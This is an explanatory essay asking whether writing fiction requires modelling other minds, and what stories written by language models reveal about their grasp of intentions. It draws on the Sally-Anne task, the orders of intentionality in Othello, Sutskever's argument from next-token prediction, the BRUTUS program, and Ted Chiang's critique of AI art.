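# Does writing fiction require modelling other minds, and what does AI fiction show about how well language models understand intentions?

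## What the question asks and whose minds are meant

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. Psychologists have studied it in apes, children and adults since the late 1970s, and literary scholars have asked what part it plays in reading and writing fiction. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write stories too, and some people treat those stories as evidence of what the programs understand. The reasoning has three premises:

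1. Only something that models minds can write compelling fiction.
2. Language models write compelling fiction.
3. Whatever models the minds of characters also understands what real people intend.

If all three hold, language models understand what real people intend.

One view accepts the whole argument. Its supporters say fiction is so full of beliefs about beliefs that no system could produce it without keeping track of them, so a good story from a machine shows that the machine does so. Another view is that fiction needs a lived point of view, which machines lack. Its supporters ask even more of a writer than premise 1 does, and they reject premise 2 because they think anything a language model writes lacks something essential. Supporters of the remaining view reject premise 1 because they think most stories rely mainly on conventions of plot and genre, and readers supply the minds themselves.

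No school of thought is organized around premise 3, but it could be false even if the other two are true. A novelist who understands every character in the book but misreads real people would be a counterexample. Even if premise 1 is false, language models may still understand people perfectly well, but their stories would no longer be proof of it.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from primate research. In 1978 Premack and Woodruff, in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, applied it to any individual that "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called it a theory because we can't observe mental states directly, but infer them and use the inferences to predict behaviour. People make these inferences very readily. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Language, Minds, and Machines*, recalls an experiment from the 1940s in which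 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a short film of moving geometrical shapes. One participant described the larger triangle as a villain spying on a pair of young lovers.

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which someone must say what a person wrongly believes rather than what is true. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner and gave it to autistic children, with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome for comparison. In the famous version, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

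A child passes the test by answering "in the basket", where Sally thinks the marble is, rather than "in the box", where it really is. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work, because if she were right, a child could answer correctly by reporting the marble's location without considering what she thinks. Leslie (2000) adds that the right answer depends on Sally's desire as well as her belief, because she will go to the basket only if she wants her marble back. Children typically begin to pass at four or five.

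### Counting minds in *Othello*

The plot of Shakespeare's *Othello* also depends on an object that is moved without someone's knowledge. Iago, an officer under the general Othello, resents the promotion of a rival, Cassio, and tries to convince Othello that his wife Desdemona is Cassio's lover. In the Folger Shakespeare Library's *Othello*, Desdemona tries to bind her husband's aching head with a handkerchief, his first gift to her. It falls and neither of them notices. Iago's wife, Emilia, picks it up and gives it to Iago. Once alone, he says that he will leave it in Cassio's lodging for Cassio to find. He then tells Othello that he has seen Cassio wipe his beard with it.

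In the next act, according to the Folger Shakespeare Library's summary, Iago places Othello where he can see Cassio but cannot hear him. Iago then gets Cassio talking about Bianca, a woman who hopes to marry him. Cassio laughs at the idea, and Othello thinks he is laughing about Desdemona. Then Bianca arrives and angrily gives the handkerchief back to Cassio, thinking it is another woman's keepsake, and Othello recognises it.

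Order of intentionality is the number of mental states nested in a thought. Iago's scheme adds up like this:

| Thought | Order |
| --- | --- |
| Desdemona loves Cassio (false) | 1 |
| Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio | 2 |
| Iago wants Othello to believe that Desdemona loves Cassio | 3 |
| The audience understands that Iago wants Othello to believe that Desdemona loves Cassio | 4 |
| Shakespeare intends the audience to understand all of this | 5 |

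The psychologist Robin Dunbar made this example well known. In *Mind the Gap; or Why Humans Are Not Just Great Apes* (2008), he also puts the audience at fourth order, and says a plot that stopped there would be dull, since a wife's secret feelings for another man need not trouble anyone. The play grips because Othello comes to believe that Cassio returns those feelings. By Dunbar's count, that raises the audience to fifth order and Shakespeare to sixth, and he builds on this step to argue that few people can write well.

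Dunbar does not write out the fifth-order sentence. Desdemona and Cassio loving each other does not add a level, because these are two separate facts at the same depth. The fifth level requires Othello to think that Desdemona knows of Cassio's love. The audience then understands that Iago wants Othello to believe that Desdemona knows that Cassio loves her. The handkerchief suggests this, because people rarely give a treasured love token to someone whose feelings they have not guessed.

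Authors also start the count in different places. Dunbar places a child who passes the Sally and Anne test at second order, because the child thinks that Sally thinks something. Gross, in *a theory of mind*, a magazine column on key studies in psychology, calls the same thought a first-order belief. The numbers below follow Dunbar in counting the thinker's own mental state.

Dunbar reports that around two-thirds of adults reach their limit at or below fifth order. In one of the experiments behind this figure, participants heard short stories, such as one about a shop worker who tries to get a raise by telling her boss that a chemist has offered her a job. They then chose between statements that packed more and more mental states into a single sentence. Van Duijn (2016), in *The lazy mindreader*, doubts that this measures how well people grasp a social situation, since they may only have lost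 track of the sentences. The chapter that makes this argument, written with Ineke Sluiter and Arie Verhagen, uses *Othello* as evidence. By the end of the second act, spectators must grasp that Iago wants Cassio to think that Desdemona means to convince Othello that Cassio never meant to cause a brawl. That is sixth order, above most people's supposed limit, yet theatregoers have managed to follow it for four centuries.

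They cope because no character speaks in such sentences. Van Duijn and co-authors find no sentence in the play that embeds more than three mental states. Ordinary language is similar. In a ten-million-word collection of spoken Dutch, a tenth of it fiction read aloud, they found no sentence with four nested clauses of thinking or saying, and only a handful with three. The play builds up to sixth order in small steps. Each episode changes what two or three characters know, and later scenes refer back to that episode as a single unit. The audience also already knows the usual motives in familiar situations such as adultery.

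This matters for premise 1 because a high count describes a summary of the plot, and a plot can reach sixth order without anyone holding six nested mental states in mind at once. Van Duijn's argument is about audiences. If it also applies to playwrights, they still need to know who believes what, but they can do so by keeping careful track from scene to scene, which is a more ordinary skill than thinking about all six states at once.

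### Character, reader and author

Premise 1 does not specify whose minds a writer has to model. There are three candidates, and the handkerchief plot draws on all of them.

A character model represents what someone in the story believes, wants and feels, and it supplies the character's motives. Emilia hands over the handkerchief to please her husband, without knowing what he plans to do with it. Cassio laughs because he is thinking of Bianca. Desdemona keeps pleading for Cassio, who has lost his post, because she does not know that her husband counts each plea against her. The scheme would fail if any one of them knew a little more.

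Suspense depends on a reader model, a representation of what the audience knows, expects and feels at each moment. In *Othello*, Iago explains his plan before he carries it out, so when Cassio laughs, spectators already know how Othello will interpret it. The Internet Shakespeare Editions introduction attributes the play's emotional power partly to how it involves the audience and leaves them helpless. *The Connell eGuide to Othello* (2015) mentions many recorded cases of spectators trying to stop Desdemona's murder.

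The play's treatment of time is the clearest sign that a model of the reader is separate from a model of the characters. Van Duijn takes up an observation by the Shakespeare editor M. R. Ridley that the action on stage moves so fast, over a couple of days, that the victims never get the chance to compare notes. That pace would also have left Desdemona and Cassio no time for an affair, so Shakespeare adds background hints that more time has passed, and audiences accept both timescales. No character's psychology explains this device, which works only on the audience and requires a good sense of what they will and will not notice.

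An author model represents what the writer of a text believes, wants and feels, and it determines the text's voice. A play has no narrator, but van Duijn points to a "guiding hand" that chooses the words and steers the audience's sympathies. Early in *Othello*, Iago dismisses Cassio as a man who knows war only from books. Shakespeare has to make the sneer convincing while letting the audience see that it is Iago's and that the play does not endorse it. A human author already has a standpoint from which to do this, but a language model is trained on the prose of millions of people and somehow has to select a standpoint for each text.

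Someone can be good at modelling characters but poor at modelling readers or authors, and vice versa. A thriller writer, for example, may create flat characters but still be very good at keeping readers in suspense. This is a problem for premise 3, which draws a conclusion about real people from characters, because character models are arguably the least relevant of the three to that step. The reader is a real person whose reactions the writer must predict. Anyone who types a request to a chatbot has written a short text, so working out what they meant requires modelling its author.

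### What counts as modelling, and what counts as needing it

"Modelling a mind" can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, a system models Othello's mind if its output is what one would expect from something that modelled it. Its Othello would act on what he has seen and never on what only Iago knows. Some philosophers would require nothing more, because they hold that a system is a believer if treating it as one reliably predicts its behaviour.

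On a stronger reading, the writer, human or machine, must have an internal state that represents, for example, "Othello thinks Cassio has the handkerchief", and must write the next scene as it does because of that state. Researchers can test this in a language model by altering the state and checking whether the story changes to match. The story alone is not enough evidence, since a system could get the scene right by imitating other scenes of jealousy.

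The strongest reading of "models minds" requires the writer to feel something of what Othello feels. This is close to what people mean when they insist on a lived point of view, and it explains how they can accept premise 1 while dismissing machine fiction. The argument is valid only if "models minds" means the same thing throughout. Someone who defends premise 1 by citing novelists who weep over their characters, and then defends premise 3 by citing a program that tracks who saw the handkerchief, is using the phrase in two different senses.

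If compelling fiction requires modelling other minds, then nobody can write it without doing so, and a single clear exception refutes the claim. Modelling minds might instead be merely helpful, so that writers who do it tend to write better but others manage by different means. Or skill at writing stories and skill at understanding others might both come from something else, such as wide reading, without either depending on the other.

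Only the prerequisite version supports premise 1, and most of the available evidence on humans cannot distinguish it from the other versions. Van Dijk notes a growing body of research in which exposure to fiction tends to improve people's theory of mind, but adds that nobody has studied the effect of creating stories in the same way. Storytelling and theory of mind develop together in children, but the correlation would look the same whether children need theory of mind to tell good stories, acquire it partly by telling stories, or owe both to a growing command of language.

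### How a language model writes a story

A language model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers with one training task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a stretch of existing text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, including novels and plays. To write something new, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. No step explicitly involves modelling minds. But suppose the text so far is "Cassio laughed, and Othello, watching from his hiding place, was sure he was laughing about". A network that gives "Desdemona" a higher probability than "Bianca" will predict better. It might do this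 by tracking what Othello believes, or by using a pattern from thousands of other stories in which jealous husbands suspect their wives.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a steady manner and limits on what it will say. Before post-training, the network will continue any text in any voice, including a murderer's confession. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then have it produce answers, which people or other models score, and adjust it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When asked for a story, the assistant still writes one token at a time, though current models often plan first in text that the user may never see. It also has to role-play, writing the words and actions of characters who are nothing like the assistant. This makes its fiction harder to judge. If its Iago is oddly considerate, the model may be unable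 to represent malice, or post-training may have taught it not to write malice, and a reader who has only the story cannot tell which.

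## The view that writing fiction requires modelling minds, so language models must do it

People who hold this view usually argue first that human novelists cannot write fiction without thinking about what other people think, and then that training on human writing pushes a language model to learn the same skill. These claims rest on different evidence, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

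### Why a novelist would need to read minds

In *Why We Read Fiction* (2006), the literary scholar Lisa Zunshine argues that novels work by exercising their readers' theory of mind. One of her examples is a lunch in Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* where Hugh Whitbread is helping Lady Bruton write a letter to *The Times*. He takes out his silver fountain pen and mentions that its makers think it will never wear out. Richard Dalloway senses that this is meant to reflect well on Hugh and on whatever he writes with the pen. Lecture slides by van Duijn (2013) put the scene in nested form: Woolf intends us to recognise that Richard is aware of what Hugh wants from Lady Bruton. Woolf leaves readers to infer most of this, and Zunshine suspects that having to do so is why some readers are afraid of Woolf.

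The psychologists Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley describe fiction as a simulation of social life. Oatley compares it to a flight simulator, because readers can practise dealing with jealous or scheming people without facing them in real life. Critics reply that most experiments on the idea have measured only short-lived gains in empathy.

Both theories are about readers, while premise 1 is about writers. They are connected because a novel leaves most mental states unstated. The writer has to choose words from which readers will infer the right mental states, and that takes some idea of how readers draw inferences. In *Othello*, for example, Iago's plot depends on Cassio asking Desdemona to plead for him, and van Duijn finds that the play presents this step five times. Iago suggests it, Cassio repeats it to himself, Iago goes over it twice when he is alone, and then Cassio does it. The repetition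 may be there to help the audience, since the characters don't need so many reminders.

Mystery writers have to plan for two kinds of reader. According to *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), a fair mystery misleads a naive reader but gives a careful one enough information to solve it. A clue has to seem innocent when it first appears but incriminating by the end.

Dunbar tries to quantify what writers need as an extra order of intentionality, which he thinks few people can manage. He also argues that no other animal tells stories because even great apes reach second order at best. He says a chimpanzee at a typewriter would not produce the works of Shakespeare even over millennia. His textbook with Barrett and Lycett proposes that people's literary skill correlates with the number of orders they can manage. Carroll, in *Literature as Social Interaction*, welcomed this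 as a link between evolutionary psychology and the critic's notion of point of view.

The number does not explain much, though. By Dunbar's own figures, about a third of adults can go beyond fifth order, which is surely far more than could write a good play. Authors are also not the only people who need the extra order. A student who explains Iago's scheme in an essay intends a reader to understand what Iago wants Othello to believe, and so reaches the same order as Shakespeare. *The Evolutionary Psychology of Writing*, a hostile blog post about the lecture, points out that if Dunbar is right, following a sixth-order story should be about as hard as writing a fifth-order one. Yet plenty of people who enjoy intricate thrillers could not write a simple one.

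These objections don't rule out the more modest claim that a writer has to anticipate what readers will conclude about the characters. This requires modelling readers at least as much as characters. The claim is based on what writing fiction seems to demand, and tests of how well novelists infer other people's mental states would be more direct evidence.

### The argument from prediction

The argument that a language model must model minds, even though it has no social experience of its own, starts with the people who wrote its training text. Their beliefs and aims shaped what they wrote, and so help to determine the next word. A system that represents those beliefs and aims can predict the next word better than one that doesn't, and training favours whatever improves prediction.

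Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to Alan Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever said that a network trained to predict text learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and he included people's hopes, dreams and motivations in that process.

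He had some evidence that prediction can have this effect. Researchers at OpenAI trained a small network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. A reviewer's opinion of a product is a simple mental state, so this was arguably a rudimentary author model. It was also an easy case, because words like "wonderful" and "broken" reveal the opinion. Sutskever also points out that networks trained only on text can report that red is more like orange than like blue, though they have never seen colours. If networks can learn that much about colours from text, they may also learn a good deal about beliefs, which people can't see either.

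Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, adds that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever made the list only had to pick primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the same holds for predicting what people say. Someone inventing nonsense words can say anything, but a predictor would have to know that person extremely well to guess the next word. In his words, GPT-4 "is being asked to model what you were thinking".

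Writing a detective novel differs from reading one in the same way. The author decides who did it and then plants the clues, while the reader has to work back from the clues to the culprit. This supports the idea that models learn about minds during training, but it makes their stories weaker evidence of it. A model writing its own mystery has no hidden answer to find, so if the doctor and the secretary are both plausible murderers, it can choose either.

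The argument also applies to nonfiction such as emails and court transcripts, which come from people with beliefs and aims too. If it works, it shows that language models represent minds whether or not premise 1 is true, and whether or not the models can write a decent story.

### Guessing the culprit

Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the next word. Huang replied that predicting that word would mean working out the strengths, weaknesses and intentions of everyone involved.

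An invented case shows how far a model could get without modelling minds. An old colonel always drinks his cocoa from a blue cup. At breakfast, in front of his nephew, his doctor and his housekeeper, he lends the cup to a visiting cousin for the rest of her stay. His secretary is in London until the afternoon, and nobody tells her. That night the cousin drinks from the blue cup and dies of poison. Nobody had any reason to harm her, so the poisoner must have been after the colonel and must have thought he still used the cup. Only the secretary thought so. She is in the same position as Sally, who left the room before Anne moved the marble.

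In another version of the book, the secretary is at breakfast, and the doctor is away instead and hears nothing about the cup. The rest stays the same.

| Cue | Secretary missed breakfast | Doctor missed breakfast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sentence calls for a name | Any of the four | Any of the four |
| The nephew quarrelled loudly with the colonel, so he is too obvious | Not the nephew | Not the nephew |
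| In this genre, the trusted helper is often guilty | The doctor | The doctor |
| Who still thought the colonel used the cup? | The secretary | The doctor |

Using the first three cues requires only word patterns and knowledge of the genre. They narrow tens of thousands of words down to a few names, and in the second version they point to the right one. But they lead to the same answer in both versions, because almost all the words are the same. A model that changes its answer when the breakfast guests change must be using something else.

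That something could still be a fairly crude rule, such as "Whoever missed the important scene did it", which fits both versions and involves no notion of belief. To defeat that rule, the author could have the housekeeper tell the secretary about the cup when she gets back, and put the doctor at the breakfast table, too absorbed in his newspaper to notice. Now the doctor is guilty, although he was in the room. A longer rule could cover this case too, but each new twist requires another exception. Eventually, tracking what each person knows becomes simpler, and this is the best reason to expect that a model trained on enough stories would do it.

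Real mysteries have been a less tidy test. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) asked GPT-4o and two related models to name the culprit in out-of-copyright mysteries. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), GPT-4o named the right culprit in 84% of the stories and did only about 1–3% worse when the characters had new names. That small drop suggests it was not simply recalling a famous murderer's name. But the models read the full texts, as *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) notes. A full text normally includes the detective's explanation, so the models may often have been reporting a solution they had just read.

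Short mystery puzzles, of about 1,200 words each, proved harder. GPT-4, the model that Sutskever was describing, solved fewer than 40% of a set of them, well below human performance, according to *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more lasting problem is that most of the tests mark only the final answer, so a correct name could come from any row of the table. *WORTH Benchmark* proposes that models should also have to pick out the sentences that support their answer.

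### What novels add to the training data

If modelling minds helps with all text, it might help more with fiction than with most, because so much of fiction is about what people want and what they think of each other. Developers train language models on a lot of fiction. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite an estimate that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

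To find out what novels contribute, the researchers trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that guesses a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. One copy learned from two billion words of Wikipedia. The other learned from the same amount of text, but a quarter of it came from novels, many of them romance and fantasy. They tested both on Wikipedia articles that neither had seen. The copy trained partly on novels did slightly worse overall, guessing 63% of the hidden words correctly, against 65% for the other copy. But it did better on a couple of dozen words, including "she", "him", "know", "want" and "could". To choose between "he" and "she", a model often has to keep track of who is who.

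The difference was much larger on unseen novels, 66% against 54%. For each of fifty authors, Roland and So also found the passage where training on novels had helped most. Every passage had several characters talking to, touching or thinking about each other. Typically one judges another's feelings from a look or a gesture. In one romance, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and realises that he wants to argue.

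So fiction does teach a model the language people use when they are working out what others think and feel. It is less clear whether it teaches the model anything about minds. Models generally get better at the kind of text they are trained on, and filling the gap in "What do you ___?" with "want" requires very little understanding of psychology. The experiment also compared novels only with an encyclopedia, which contains almost no conversation, so film scripts or chat logs might have had the same effect. BERT is also tiny by current standards, and a larger model might learn more from the same books.

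Some evidence from children suggests that language alone can improve theory of mind. Van Duijn cites an experiment in which one group of children practised with sentences that put one person's perspective inside another's. They later did better on theory-of-mind tests than children who had practised with other kinds of language. However, these children already lived among people and could relate the sentences to that experience.

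### Being rewarded for a skill and learning it

Even if modelling minds would help a network to predict text, training may have found some other way to do well. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised versions of this problem. One complained that the title is about what the models are, while the argument covers only the task they are trained on. Another, defending Yudkowsky, conceded that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system will reach. In 2024 a commenter added that developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback, so an argument about pure prediction covered only part of what shaped them.

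A rough calculation shows how weak the reward can be. Training penalises a model by −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. With four suspects, a blind guess gives the murderer a probability of one quarter, so the penalty is 2 bits. For a model that has solved the case and is 95% sure, the penalty is about 0.07 bits. Solving the murder therefore reduces the penalty by just under 2 bits, once, in a book of perhaps 100,000 words. In the experiment by Roland and So, training on novels reduced the penalty by about 1 bit per word of fiction. Over a whole book, that is roughly 50,000 times the gain from naming the murderer, and much of it probably came from learning habits of style and dialogue.

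Supporters of the argument can reply that characters' minds matter long before the last page. What the secretary knows affects what she asks, what she avoids mentioning and what startles her, so a model that keeps track of her knowledge predicts thousands of words slightly better. The same ability helps with other novels, emails and court transcripts. A network has limited capacity, and one general method may use less of it than a separate method for each genre. This is a good reason to expect larger and better-trained models to represent minds more often and more accurately, though it does not establish that any particular model does.

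Even if a model represents minds, it might not do so the way people do. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if it did, because predicting people is a different task from being a person. This counts against premise 3, because a model with an alien way of handling characters might make mistakes about real people that no human would make.

At the opposite extreme, some critics say that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor, so nothing in it can resemble a belief about beliefs. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that this confuses how a system was trained with how it works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic are not thinking about either. The essay also cites a study by Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to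 track how far along the line it is, and it represents that position as a point on a helical curve in a six-dimensional space.

Prediction can evidently lead a network to represent something the text never states, in this case how many characters have gone by. But nobody could have worked out from the training task that the network would represent this count as a helix. The researchers had to look inside the network, and anyone who wants to know whether a model writing about Othello represents what he believes about the handkerchief would have to do the same.

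## The view that fiction needs a lived point of view, which machines lack

Sutskever infers what a machine must have learned from how it was trained. People who think fiction needs a lived point of view start instead from what machines lack, and conclude that machines can't write compelling fiction. Their argument is valid, but a single compelling story by a machine would show that one of its premises is false. Either the machine has a point of view, or fiction doesn't need one.

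Two of the best-known defenders of this view built a story-writing program themselves.

### How BRUTUS wrote about betrayal

In the 1990s Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, and David Ferrucci, a computer scientist at IBM, developed BRUTUS, a program that produces very short stories about betrayal. *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity* (Bringsjord and Ferrucci, 2000) includes one in which Dave Striver, a doctoral student, needs three signatures on his dissertation. Professor Hart tells him it is first-rate and promises to sign at the defence, but then sits motionless, and Dave fails. Later Hart sits alone in his office, saddened, and tries to think of ways to help Dave, and the reader realises that Hart has hidden the betrayal even from himself.

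Bringsjord and Ferrucci believed that a storyteller needs a command of great literary themes, and that a program needs those themes in logical form. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 7.3*, a close reading of the system, reprints their code for betrayal. In plain English, A betrays B if:

- B has a goal, and A has a plan to thwart it.
- As part of the plan, A falsely claims to support B's goal.
- B believes the claim.

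Hart therefore wants Dave to believe that Hart wants him to pass. This is a third-order thought, like Iago's in *Othello*.

The version that ran, BRUTUS1, used a simpler template with slots for two people, their goals, a lie, a place and an evil action. The template did not require the victim to believe the lie. The program searched its database for two characters who fitted, and it found Hart and Striver because its makers had written them in by hand, along with Hart's plan to lie and then refuse to sign. It then ran the events, with an ordinary committee member following a rule to sign when the chairman asked and Hart following his plan. Next, a story grammar, which is a set of rules for a story's contents and their order, specified a setting, the characters' goals, the promise, the evil action and the victim's reaction. Further rules turned each item into sentences and added literary touches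 such as ivy-covered clocktowers.

Wardrip-Fruin concludes that the program did not need its definition of betrayal. It could have produced the same story by picking a character at random, because its makers had already specified who would do what to whom.

In 1999 a website asked its visitors to pick out the BRUTUS story from a set of five, and only 25% of about 2,000 voters got it right, when guessing would have given 20%. Bringsjord and Ferrucci put scare quotes around "authored", since two humans had spent years working out how to produce such prose. BRUTUS is therefore not a counterexample to premise 1, because the people who built it had to understand Hart's self-deception.

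### Knowing what it is like

Bringsjord did not expect better engineering to change this. In MIT Technology Review's *Chess is Too Easy* (1998), he argued that people cannot produce literature without "feeling what it's like to be these characters". He cited Henrik Ibsen, who said he had to penetrate "into the last wrinkle" of a character's soul, and predicted that humans would always be better at first-rate storytelling, even in stories of under 500 words. According to Mind Matters' *Can AI Write the Great American Novel?* (2020), he later made the same case with Flannery O'Connor's novel *The Violent Bear It Away*. He was struck by how O'Connor makes readers feel what a character feels in a few sentences, and he credited this to her consciousness.

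The book turns the idea into a formal argument. In its example, Alvin has never met a long-lost friend and doesn't know what it is like until he does. Bringsjord and Ferrucci infer that formulas cannot capture what an experience is like. They think sophisticated fiction depends on such knowledge and that a computer has only formulas to work with, so they conclude that a computer can't write such fiction.

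The philosopher Ronald de Sousa (2000), in a review that shares the book's title, objects that a thought experiment shows only what we think we would think in some situation. Perhaps someone with enough second-hand knowledge could work out what the reunion would feel like. Bringsjord and Ferrucci need to prove that this is impossible, but one of their premises simply assumes it is. There is also a gap later in the argument, because even if Alvin does learn something when his friend walks in, he might still have been able to write a moving reunion scene the week before.

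Human writers often portray feelings they have never had. Stephen Crane, born six years after the American Civil War ended, wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, a novel about a frightened young soldier that many veterans found convincing.

Defenders of the view can answer that Crane had at least been frightened and ashamed. He said he got his sense of battle from the football field. A human writer can build an unfamiliar feeling out of familiar ones, which a machine can't do if it feels nothing. It can still draw on thousands of descriptions by people who had the feeling. Poets & Writers' *The Antithesis of Inspiration*, an essay that stresses how much writers owe to their unhappy childhoods, concedes that they also draw on other people's stories and books.

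The disagreement is therefore about whether a writer can work from second-hand accounts alone, and stories could provide some evidence. Many books describe first love, but very few people have described living with certain rare illnesses. If writers need to draw on their own feelings, machines should do much worse than human novelists when writing about the rare illness, even if they come close on first love. If the gap is the same for both subjects, a lack of feeling is probably not the reason for it.

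Bringsjord and Ferrucci also limited their case to logic-based computing, leaving out neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models. De Sousa suspected that scaling up a machine might make its creativity much harder to dismiss. Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, assumed that no system would learn to create full-blooded characters by numerical training. The same article proposes the Lovelace test, which a machine passes if it can repeatedly produce something, such as a fine story, that its designers cannot explain. BRUTUS clearly fails, but language models have a much better claim to pass because their developers can't fully trace how they arrive at a story. Bringsjord treats creativity and consciousness as separate marks of a person, though, so a machine could pass the test without refuting his claim about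 feeling.

### Ten thousand choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a widely discussed case against machine fiction in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024). He describes art as the result of a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story involves about ten thousand of them, and someone who types a hundred-word prompt has made only about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. Chiang thinks it can either average the choices of other writers, which makes the story bland, or imitate one writer, which makes it derivative.

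It is imprecise to call a language model's writing an "average" of its training data. If half the stories in that data end with a wedding and half with a funeral, the model will write one or the other, not a blend. But language models do favour likely words, and prose that always uses the likeliest word soon becomes dull.

Chiang also argues that language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can easily produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone. A dog can communicate that it is happy to see someone without using words. In a later talk published by TU Dresden, he called art "a concentrated form of intention".

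The first argument, about choices, may depend on the second, about intentions. If only something with intentions can make choices, counting choices adds little to the case. Otherwise, a model that writes ten thousand words has made about ten thousand choices of its own, and what matters is how good they are.

*Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024) grants that the programs lack thought and intention, but objects that people can still make art with them. Chiang partly agrees about images, citing the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than a hundred thousand pictures to get the twenty in an exhibition. He is more doubtful about prose, and told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025) that he finds it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, one novelist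 reports the opposite, saying that the models brought unexpected and uncanny turns to the prose. However, this is little evidence about premise 2, because if the novelist supplies the intention and selects the best sentences, the novelist is writing the fiction with a model's help.

### Experience, stance and intention

Chiang writes that ChatGPT "feels nothing and desires nothing", and in the same sentence calls this a lack of intention. Bringsjord moves just as quickly from feeling what it is like to be a character to adopting that character's point of view. There are at least three separate claims here: that a machine has no experiences, that it has no stance (no settled attitude of its own about what is cruel, funny or worth noticing), and that it does not intend to tell anyone anything. A person can have some of these without the others. A political speechwriter has experiences and means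 to persuade an audience, but may be arguing for someone else's stance.

If fiction depends on lived experience, the details in machine fiction should be ones that other writers have already recorded, and people who know the subject at first hand should notice. Kirsch (2026) goes further in *Why AI Can Never Replace Human Ingenuity*, predicting that AI writing will never challenge how we see things, even when someone asks it to. He thinks writers find new ways of using language by going back to their experience of reality.

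A recent scandal seems to fit this view. In October 2026 *El País* reported that an AI detector had attributed 99% of a prize-winning Peruvian novel to AI. The author, David Silva Rojas, denies using AI, and the publisher has upheld the award. Tipismana Urbano, whose relatives worked the land in the region where the novel is set, writes in *The Part About the Machines* (2026) that the book is full of "mawkish clichés" about working-class life there. But human novelists write clichés too, and she wrote after the accusation became public.

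Measurements of the text are not easy to interpret either. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) compared stories by four models with human fiction in English and German, and found that the models wrote too much about space as something perceived and too little about space as somewhere to act. This is nearly the reverse of what one might expect from a writer without senses, who would seem likely to neglect what characters see and hear. A defender of the view could say that the models overdo sensory description because they have only ever read it. That may be right, but if both too little and too much sensory description would confirm the view, it predicts very little.

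If language models lack a point of view, the judgements in their stories should seem borrowed. Stories about a thief, a soldier and an adulterer would all reach the same safe moral, or the narrator's attitude would change for no reason in the plot. Wang and Zhou (2026) provide some support for this in *SAGE*, where stories by older models fell short of human ones by about twice as much on cultural critique and philosophical depth as on emotion.

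Still, a text can express a stance that its producer does not hold. When Dave Striver reflects that universities are free of the merciless trials of business, the narrator interrupts to correct him. That dry view of academic life came from Bringsjord and Ferrucci. A language model might likewise take its stance from its prompt, from the writers in its training data or from post-training. Developers could presumably train a model to express stronger and odder opinions without giving it any experiences, so this is the claim that better training is most likely to overturn.

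Intention is the hardest of the three to test, because the word has two senses. In the more modest sense, a writer with an intention aims at an effect and chooses details that serve it. A text written without such an aim should be predictable from word to word and loosely connected overall. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses stories that people and models wrote for the same sequences of film images, and concludes that the human stories are both less predictable and more cohesive. The difference in predictability is weak evidence that models lack such an aim, since a habit of choosing likely words would also explain it. The difference in cohesion is stronger evidence, although the models might aim at an effect and achieve it poorly.

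In the stronger sense, a lived point of view requires someone who wants to tell you something, even if that wish doesn't show in the words. Chiang's example is an advertisement in which a father uses Google's Gemini to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. He says that a letter by the girl herself would probably have looked like countless others, but would have mattered because it was heartfelt. Greene (2025), in *If We Let AI Tell Our Stories*, similarly worries that AI storytelling will be "one more way for us not to know each other". *LLMs and Literature* quotes a writer who goes further and says that readers' inability to tell an AI essay from a human one is not enough to show that the two have the same literary value.

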